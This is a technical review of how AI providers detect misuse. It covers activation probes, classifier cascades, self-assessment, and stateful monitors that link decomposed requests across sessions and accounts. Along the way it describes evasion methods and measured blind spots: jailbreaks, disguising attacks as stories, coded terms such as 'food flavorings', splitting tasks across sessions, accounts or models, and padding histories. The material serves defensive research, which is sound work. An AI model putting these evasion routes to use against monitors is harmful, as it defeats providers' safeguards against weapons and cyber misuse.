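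$$z_t = w\cdot\psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $\psi_t$, and $b$ is a constant. The sum $z_t$, called a logit, can take any value, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability of harm. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. Engineers run labelled conversations through the model, record the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels.

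Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the Anthropic team behind the exchange classifier, estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

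*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic project by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, measured how much saving computation this way reduces accuracy. Linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. A detector made by retraining the model's final layer outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size, but it takes much more computation than a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum.

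### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

A probe that monitors a response in progress has to score every token, but its training labels usually apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, and only one goes on to describe a forbidden procedure. The paragraph then appears in the training data once as "harmful" and once as "harmless", and an ordinary loss pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout it. Long conversations are also a problem because one odd token among thousands can end the response.

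Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to the training. They averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, that token alone would give a probability above 99.9%, but the average logit of −3.25 gives about 4%. A harmful passage usually spans many tokens, so its score stays high after averaging.

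They also weighted the loss towards the tokens that score as most harmful. With $y$ as the label of the whole exchange and BCE as the same penalty that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers used, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t a_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_{s}/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are, and the team set it to 1. At that value, a token with an averaged logit of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as a token at −4. In the conversation that turns harmful, nearly all the weight falls on the passage that looks harmful, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening paragraph as harmless. In the conversation that stays harmless, the weight falls on the most suspicious token, so training mostly corrects the false positive that would have stopped the response. As $\tau$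 approaches zero, only the highest-scoring token matters, similar to the highest-score rule that Anthropic phased in when it trained the earlier output classifier.

In use, the probe replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average. This mixes a fixed fraction of each new logit into a running average, so the server stores one number per conversation instead of sixteen.

To test the changes, the team ran a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each change reduced the number of attacks the probe missed, and using both reduced it most. A probe reading every layer missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes reading fewer layers missed more. The full probe beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost matched the larger one, which the team had fine-tuned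 from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. The recorded attempts came from people trying to beat other systems, so nobody had yet tried to fool the probe itself.

### Evidence from high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with language-model monitors on a broader target. It defines an interaction as high-stakes if the context suggests that the model's output could lead to significant real-world harm. This includes a patient asking about chest pain, so the study doesn't test misuse detection specifically. It is a good test of whether probes still work on data unlike their training data, because the researchers trained them on conversations generated by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, most of which contain real human text.

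The probes read one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. They performed about as well as monitors built from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and used roughly a millionth of the computation. Performance here is measured by AUROC, the chance that a random high-stakes case scores higher than a random low-stakes one. When McKenzie and colleagues held the false-positive rate to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither could be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user. They suggest that probes could work as an initial filter at false-positive rates of 20 to 40%, where recall is much higher.

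Even these figures come from a fairly easy test, since half the cases were high-stakes and the team had removed any cases where GPT-4o's label was ambiguous or uncertain. But probes need little data to adapt to a new setting. Adding 32 labelled samples from the target setting improved performance, and with more samples the probes outperformed the best prompted monitor.

### What long inputs did to Google's probes

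The hardest test of generalisation so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The attack prompts they trained on were mostly well under 10,000 tokens. In some tests, they put a harmful request before, after or among whole code repositories, in prompts approaching a million tokens. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attacks as stories.

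| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Highest single token, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Highest 10-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
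| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The plain linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token, and a 200-token request makes up about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but a million tokens of code can still outweigh the few that matter. Using only the highest token score risks false alarms, since any one of a million harmless tokens might score high. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and then uses the highest average. This keeps a short harmful passage from being diluted and prevents one stray token from deciding the result.

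Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it raised the training cost 22-fold because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The selected probe had nearly the same overall error after training only on short examples.

The poor result in the moving-average row is only weak evidence against Anthropic's probe, which also uses a moving average but was trained with a window and a weighted loss. Google trained its version as a plain average, without either, and added the moving average afterwards. Anthropic's offline comparison doesn't show how its probe performs on longer conversations, because it cut them off at 20,000 tokens. A team whose model accepts longer inputs should test its own probe at full length before relying on it.

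None of the design changes did much to improve detection of disguised attacks. The selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks rewritten as stories and 26% of those that built up over several turns, about twice the rates for prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, although Kramár and colleagues had chosen thresholds with a rule that weighted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. At that rate, 10 million ordinary coding prompts a day would produce 70,000 false positives. Google's production probes for Gemini drew on this work, but the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

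### The Iris Cyber Probe

A trace, the full record of an agent's run, is normally long. It includes the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, and a harmful step may take up one paragraph of it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which the company Reflection AI designed to find that paragraph. The probe reads one layer of Reflection's model Beam and has about 350,000 parameters.

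Iris is recurrent, which means that it carries a memory from token to token. The memory $h_t$ is a list of 128 numbers, updated as

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,\tilde h_t$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is new information from the current token and $g_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to replace. (Both are lists of 128 numbers, and the multiplication is entry by entry.) A moving average does the same with a fixed $g$. Iris computes $g_t$ from the activations, so it can learn to hold on to a suspicious instruction through pages of routine output. The work per token stays the same however long the trace becomes.

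Its labels are also finer than those of most earlier probes. A language model divided each training trace into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. A judge then applied a fixed set of policy questions to each chunk, and left it unlabelled if the possible answers led to different verdicts. The training set had about a million labelled chunks. For comparison, Reflection trained matched probes with one label per trace. These were much worse at locating harm but slightly better at deciding whether a trace contained any.

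Reflection leads with a comparison to Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text of each chunk and its context. The team set each detector's thresholds to flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of harmless validation traces.

| | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
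| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful traces flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the 5% setting, the gap between Iris and Kimi K3 shrinks from 20 points on chunks to 1.5 points on whole traces. Iris is much better at marking where the harm is, which matters for a system designed to interrupt one action and let the rest of the session continue. For a reviewer who only needs to know which sessions to open, the two are nearly equal at that setting, and Iris does better at the stricter one. The comparison also favours Iris because it was trained on the judge's labels, which took many calls per chunk, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt and a single call.

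The 5% limit cannot be compared with the refusal rates providers report for production, because Reflection set it on traces chosen to be difficult. Many of those traces were legitimate security work that resembles an attack, whereas production traffic is mostly recipes, essays and ordinary code. On the 3,217 harmless coding sessions mentioned earlier, the same setting flagged 0.56%, and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. These are rates per session, so they cannot be compared with rates per query either. An engineer can use Reflection's tests to rank the methods, but needs live traffic to learn how many customers a threshold would interrupt.

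Reflection also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when attacks that Iris flagged by the end of the response were counted as stopped. Attackers had elicited 77 of 88 forbidden behaviours, and Iris missed at least one successful attack for 16 of those. The attacking agent had no feedback from Iris, so these figures don't show how well Iris would withstand an attacker who could probe it for weaknesses. On single requests without an agent's trace, all three language models that Reflection tested performed better than Iris at low false-positive rates.

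Running the probe takes more resources than its arithmetic alone suggests. With Beam on four graphics processors and 64 people using it at once, Iris reduced output by 4.8% when it shared one of the four, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving Iris a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6%. That figure is the relevant one for users' experience, but it doesn't account for the extra processor, which lowered output per processor by about a fifth.

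### The cost of a cascade

Probes are cheap and miss things, and language-model classifiers are accurate and expensive. A cascade uses both: a cheap detector screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. If screening costs $c_1$ per conversation, the second stage costs $c_2$, and the first stage escalates a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The small model used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If running the large model on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the small model accounts for 77% of that.

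| First stage | $c_1$ | Share escalated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the large model reads everything | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Small language model | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Small language model, half as many escalated | 0.33 | 5% | 0.38 |
| Probe | about 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Probe | about 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

When a language model reads all traffic in the first stage, halving the number of escalations saves little. Replacing that model with a probe saves most of the cost. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from escalated traffic, and because harmful traffic is rare, the share escalated is close to the probe's false-positive rate. A false positive in the first stage only triggers one call to the second stage, which the user never notices, so the probe's threshold can be far looser than one that decides refusals.

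The second stage can't correct the first stage's misses, because it never receives those conversations. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful conversations and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%, and improving the second stage can't raise that above 95%. Anthropic's team therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its own collection.

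Google's cascade passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to a language model only if the score falls between the two. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper version, at around a fiftieth of Flash's cost, still had a lower error than Flash alone, although Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the error bars overlap.

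McKenzie and colleagues also sent uncertain cases to a language model, but defined uncertainty as closeness to the median score. That rule suited their test sets, where half the cases were high-stakes and the median therefore fell near the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes cases. In live traffic with one harmful conversation in 100,000, the median conversation is plainly harmless, so the rule would waste the language model's compute on harmless conversations. Fixed score thresholds, chosen using attacks and checked against real traffic, avoid this problem.

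Combining detectors can improve accuracy as well as reduce computation. On Anthropic's recorded attacks, a weighted average of a probe's logits and those of the Haiku-based classifier missed fewer attacks than either detector alone, and fewer than an average of two language-model classifiers. The team found that the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe's mistakes were more independent. The team chose the weights on the same attacks it used to measure the result, which slightly overstates the benefit of combining them, but equal weights did nearly as well as the best weights.

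### Anthropic's production system

By January 2026 both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed cascades that begin with a probe, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Anthropic's is the better documented. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange during generation, and if the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines their logits:

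$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe's score therefore still affects the result after the probe has escalated a case, but a strong opposing score from the classifier can outweigh it. If the probe gives a logit of 2 (88% likely to be harmful) and the classifier gives −4 (2%), the combined logit is −0.7, or about 33%.

Anthropic measured the system in a shadow deployment, running it on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. In December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those escalated.

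Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four designs. The earliest, from the previous generation, has separate input and output classifiers. They set its computing use at 100 for comparison.

| | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
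| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The production system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier and one-eighth of that of the cascade of two language models. The formula predicts the eightfold saving almost exactly (0.43 divided by 0.055). Part of the remaining saving came from moving the larger classifier to a newer model and speeding up the serving software, which had already cut compute about threefold. A provider starting from an efficient classifier should therefore expect a smaller gain.

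The probe greatly reduced the compute required, but the refusal rate stayed similar. Anthropic contrasts the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% it published in 2025, but the two designs in the middle of the table refused slightly fewer queries than the production system did.

Paid red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack that worked on all eight test questions. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the designs just before it. If its true rate of vulnerabilities were the same as the two-model cascade's, there would still be about a 48% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 attempts. The results also depend on the attackers' skill. Experts working outside the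 bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-model cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools, after the programme itself had produced none.

### Screening by topic

The first stage can screen for topic rather than harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe OpenAI's two-tier monitor for biology, in which a fast classifier determines only whether a conversation concerns biology. A model that uses more compute then judges the conversations that do. Anthropic's first stage, by contrast, looks for jailbreak attempts.

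Topics are easier to label than intentions. The topic filter may also hold up better against false pretexts, because a question about pathogens is still about pathogens when an attacker invents an innocent reason for asking it. It is more vulnerable to coded language, however. Red-teamers got past Anthropic's older output classifier by having the model call reagents "food flavorings", and a filter looking for biology could miss a conversation that appears to be about cooking.

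If the first stage flags every conversation on a subject, the second stage's workload depends on how common that subject is. If 2% of conversations concerned biology, the second stage would read about 2% of traffic, including conversations with students and lecturers. Flagging every conversation about hacking would work badly on a service with many programmers, because a filter broad enough to catch requests for exploits would also escalate much of the ordinary debugging. For a common subject, the first stage has to look for something narrower than the topic.

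OpenAI uses activation probes to monitor its own agents for misconduct, which is a different problem from misuse by customers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which the probes run first, a model reviews what they flag, agents then investigate, and people respond at the end.

### Who can use a probe

Because a probe needs a model's activations, only the provider or someone hosting an open model on their own machines can run one. A business that buys access through an API doesn't get the activations, so it has to use text classifiers.

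A probe also works only with the model it was trained on. Its weights apply to particular positions in that model's activations, and those positions mean something else in the next version, so every release needs a new probe. Training one is quick compared with training a language model if the team has kept its labelled conversations. The team can run the same text through the new model, record the new activations and fit the weights again. It also needs to set new thresholds.

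Getting activations out of a production server takes engineering work. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes several obstacles. Servers split long prompts into pieces, so the activations for one document arrive in several batches. A large model runs across several processors, eight in the case of Kimi K2, and each may hold only part of a vector. Servers also record their sequence of operations in advance for speed, which makes it awkward to insert a step that runs only sometimes. Reflection has published instructions for connecting Iris to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that many companies use to serve models, which should spare other teams some of the work.

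Probes are also hard to build for new kinds of harm, because they need labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons in open models as detectors, choosing them by the text that activates them and their effect on the output. These detectors needed no training, and they generally found harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. They could therefore be useful in the first days after a new kind of misuse appears.

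Anthropic also reuses the model's computation without a probe. After each response, it adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. The server still holds Claude's computation on that conversation, so the assessment only requires processing the instruction and generating a few words. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5's self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones among them. Since June 2026, self-assessment has exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

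The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so harm that both miss does not lower it. The model also assesses itself only after responding, which is too late to stop the response, and whatever persuaded it to help is still in the conversation. A probe can interrupt a response partway through but produces only a number, while self-assessment gives an analyst a written explanation. A business without access to activations could imitate self-assessment by adding a message to the end of a conversation.

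## Detecting misuse spread over many requests and accounts

The classifiers and probes described so far judge one conversation at a time. A decomposition attack gets past them by keeping anything recognisably harmful out of each conversation. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an OpenAI threat report, in which people seeking remote jobs under false identities asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same things in the same words, so a better classifier of single requests would not help.

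A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier requests and uses it to judge the current one. The main difficulty is deciding which earlier requests belong with the current one. The monitor will miss the attack if it connects too few, and it can make innocent people's requests look like part of an attack if it connects too many.

### Early work on images and combined models

Stateful detection for machine-learning models began with image classifiers. An attacker who can query a classifier but not inspect it can search for a tiny change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. The search takes many queries, each only slightly different from the last. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for this repetition. It stores each account's recent queries as short lists of numbers, produced by an encoder $E$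 that gives similar pictures similar numbers. For a new query $x$, it computes the average distance to the $k$ closest stored queries:

$$d(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert E(x)-E(x_i)\rVert_2$$

A small $d(x)$ means the account keeps sending near-copies. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order. In their scheme, the service cancels an account when it detects an attack, so they measured the defence by how many accounts an attacker would use up.

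Later work found problems with this approach for both defenders and users. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that the detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. For that reason, *MalProtect* (2023), a defence for malware classifiers, pools queries from all users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that harmless users also send similar queries, such as successive stills from a security camera. Monitors for language models also have both problems.

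*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can also divide a task between models. One test asked for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused and Llama 2 70B usually lacked the skill, so neither alone succeeded in more than about 3% of 300 cases. Together they succeeded in 43%, as graded by GPT-4. Claude produced only harmless code, so its provider would have had no harmful output to detect. Even if the provider of the stronger model connects its own records well, it may therefore hold only part of the evidence.

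### Monitors that follow one conversation

The simplest stateful monitor for a language model is a sequential monitor, which reads the conversation so far each time a message arrives and judges the requests together. Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lightweight one in 2025, along with DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful and harmless tasks split into steps. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, their monitor read the stream of user prompts and was credited for any flag it raised at or before the step that made the harmful goal achievable. They found that mixing in unrelated harmless steps made the attacks harder to recognise.

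The same benchmark paper turned 1,165 of these tasks into simulated agent conversations and compared several monitors on them, all running on the same model. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read only the agent's current message flagged 78% of the harmful conversations, while a sequential monitor flagged 96%.

Timing was much worse. In each harmful conversation, the researchers marked the window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal. At its best setting within the 10% limit, the sequential monitor raised its first flag inside that window in only 17% of cases, and most of the other flags came too early. A version that read the same history but judged only the agent's current action still flagged 94% of harmful conversations, and its first flag fell inside the window in 43%. An automatic system that acts on early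 flags will interrupt people before the agent has done anything wrong.

These recall figures probably overstate how well the monitors would work in practice. A monitor could flag 78% of the conversations from single messages, so many of them contained a message that looked harmful by itself. A 10% false-positive rate is also far too high for live traffic.

Sequential monitoring requires much more computation as conversations grow. If the monitor rereads the whole conversation after each message, it processes 5,050 messages' worth of text over 100 equally long messages, unless the server can reuse its earlier computation. The monitor also has no information from earlier chats when the user opens a new one.

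*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much it helps an attacker to start new chats. It tested nine models on two harmful goals, in 1,080 runs, and counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist. On average, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over the turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when it was spread over separate sessions. Splitting the task made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

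### Keeping a record for each account

A provider can connect separate chats through the account that sent them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues created *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* to test this, because earlier benchmarks gave attackers little reason to split a task. They wanted questions that a weak model could not answer, that safety-trained models would refuse, and that strong models could answer if they were willing. Of 4,800 generated candidates, only 50 biology questions survived, and they added some on cybersecurity. They define misuse uplift as

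$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of questions the attacker gets right with a strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model gets right alone. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, mostly because it refused, and decomposition raised this to 50.6%. The uplift is smaller than the gap between those figures, because the questions were multiple-choice and the weak model could guess.

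The team then measured detection by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. On single prompts, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 for jailbreaks and 0.60 for decomposed requests. Fine-tuning it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. This test favours the defender, who would not normally have samples of the attack in advance.

One method evaluates users instead of single prompts by keeping a buffer for each account. A classifier scores every prompt, the buffer keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones, and a language model reads them together. With Llama 3 70B as the reader, AUROC for decomposition attacks rose from 0.71 on single prompts to 0.86. With the smaller fine-tuned Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depended largely on a reader that could connect the prompts. The buffer was also more robust than a window of the most recent prompts, which ordinary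 requests can quickly fill. But false positives rose significantly when harmful prompts made up a small share of an account's history.

Heavy users are a problem for any buffer of this kind. If the classifier rates 1% of a biologist's prompts as suspicious, 3,000 prompts are enough to fill all 30 places. Telling the reader how many prompts the account has sent would help the biologist, but it would also help an attacker who pads an account with harmless requests.

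#### Counting what the user has obtained

Isak and Dressman record what the model has provided to an account, because people can easily misstate why they want something. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which components they contain, giving a vector $v_j$ of zeros and ones for session $j$. The account's inventory is

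$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

where $\lor$ means that a component counts as present if any session produced it. The monitor flags the account when the inventory covers a set fraction of the components for any attack. An analyst can then see exactly which components triggered the alert.

They tested three detectors on 336 scenarios, drawing the harmless ones from real ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. One that selected the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Magnet's advantage over the message selector was clearer when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. At 25 copies, the selector's recall fell from 59% to 43% because the copies crowded out other evidence, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

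Magnet never removes anything from an inventory, so long-standing customers risk being falsely flagged. Suppose an attack has five components that are all common in web development, and each of a developer's sessions has an independent 1% chance of producing each one. After 300 sessions, there is about a 78% chance that the developer's inventory would contain all five. A production version would need to let old components expire, or require evidence that the components had been used together. Magnet would also miss any attack whose components nobody had listed.

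### Matching requests across accounts

An attacker can split requests among several accounts so that each has only a short record. A monitor can respond by searching all users' earlier requests for related ones, but ordinary text search is poorly suited to this. For example, questions about ticket security features and questions about online resale sites share little wording, though both could help with the same fraud.

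Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a small encoder to place requests with the same underlying purpose close together. For each new request, their system retrieves the nearest earlier ones and passes the whole group to a guard model. With Llama 3.1 8B as the guard, recall on harmful tasks rose from 49.5% with one retrieved request to 76.5% with five, while precision fell from 92.9% to 91.2%.

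Requests on similar subjects caused the encoder to make more errors than a large volume of requests did. When it searched 50,000 real chatbot queries, its top match had the same purpose as the new request 95.7% of the time. Adding requests that resembled the new one but had different purposes cut this to 77.2%. Liao and colleagues warn that the system could block harmless users by retrieving unrelated requests and combining them into what looks like a harmful plan.

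*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account data. One encoder groups requests by inferred harmful purpose, and a second, unmodified encoder checks against grouping people who merely share a topic. TwinGate caught more than 76% of malicious tasks at a false-positive rate below 0.2%. That rate is low for a research system, but wrongly flagging 0.2% of 10 million daily requests would still produce 20,000 false alarms a day.

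### The online stateful monitor

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) combined these ideas in a monitor for live traffic. They first built an attack that spread hacking tasks across agents on separate accounts. At modest false-positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation, but caught the distributed attack only about 20% of the time.

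For each new request, their monitor works as follows.

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives it a suspicion score $s$ between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector $e$, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors.
3. The system compares $e$ with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. If the closest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
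4. The cluster stores the request with its score, after removing duplicates. It can contain requests from any number of accounts.
5. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to allow the new request.

In step 5, the system adds up the cluster's $k$ highest scores and compares the total with a threshold. With $k=5$ and a threshold of 2.5, for example, five requests scoring 0.55 each would trigger a review, though none would alone. The language model is instructed to treat similar activity in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security exercises.

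Clustering makes the search affordable. With $M$ clusters and vectors of length $d$, the cost per request is

$$T = C_{\text{score}} + O(dM + M\log M) + q\,C_{\text{review}}$$

where $q$ is 1 if the request triggers a review and 0 otherwise. If a service had a million stored conversations in 2,000 clusters, the monitor would make 2,000 comparisons per request instead of a million. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of the ordinary monitor. Anthropic's Clio also groups conversations, but it does so offline, for analysts.

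#### What it caught

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid the attacks among harmless conversations from coding agents and web assistants. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request in it, and counted each harmless conversation that contained a refusal as a false positive.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
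|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%, at the same false-positive rate of 1.47%. To catch 85% of attacks, the ordinary monitor had to refuse twice as many harmless conversations as the stateful one. The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

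The team found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. More traffic gives each cluster more chances to collect harmless requests that look suspicious together. The table doesn't show this narrowing clearly because its 10-to-1 and 100-to-1 results come from different false-positive rates. Even the 100-to-1 ratio is far from the earlier example of one harmful conversation in 100,000.

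A false-positive rate of 1.47% would be hard to accept in production. A service with 10 million conversations a day would refuse about 147,000 harmless ones. Anthropic's production cascade for weapons-related requests would have refused 0.05% of queries, but that rate is per query rather than per conversation, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, a conversation with 30 queries would have a 1.5% chance of at least one refusal. Even so, at its published settings the stateful monitor is better suited to selecting cases for further checks than to refusing requests.

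An engineer also can't put these results directly into the precision formula, because recall here is per attack while the false-positive rate is per conversation. An attack that spans many conversations gives the monitor many chances to catch it.

#### Repeated jailbreaks

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that changes in wording could scatter one attack over neighbouring clusters, so the team changed the monitor to consider several related clusters at once. They also found that ambiguous examples stayed in the clusters too long and caused false positives. Removing duplicates and ranking the remaining evidence by how suspicious it was helped reduce these.

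The monitor also became better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts built up in other sessions, which nobody had designed it to do. People developing a jailbreak tend to try variations of it, and these resemble one another even when the person changes accounts. More text within a single conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens. A provider could therefore benefit somewhat from clustering across accounts even if decomposition attacks are rare.

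Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say their monitor does not solve distributed misuse. An attacker who works hard enough to disguise each part of a task can still hide evidence and complete some of it.

### Account links as evidence

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defence cannot tell from the content of requests who is pooling the answers, because strangers and one person with several accounts can send identical requests. A defence therefore needs other evidence or constraints, such as reliable links between accounts or a cost for opening new ones.

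Isak and Dressman suggest payment methods, device fingerprints, authentication tokens and network addresses as possible links between accounts. These vary in strength, since thousands of people may share a university's network address but few strangers share a payment card. Links can add evidence that the text of the requests doesn't contain, but they don't prove misuse, because colleagues at a security company may share a card, a network and a legitimate interest in exploits.

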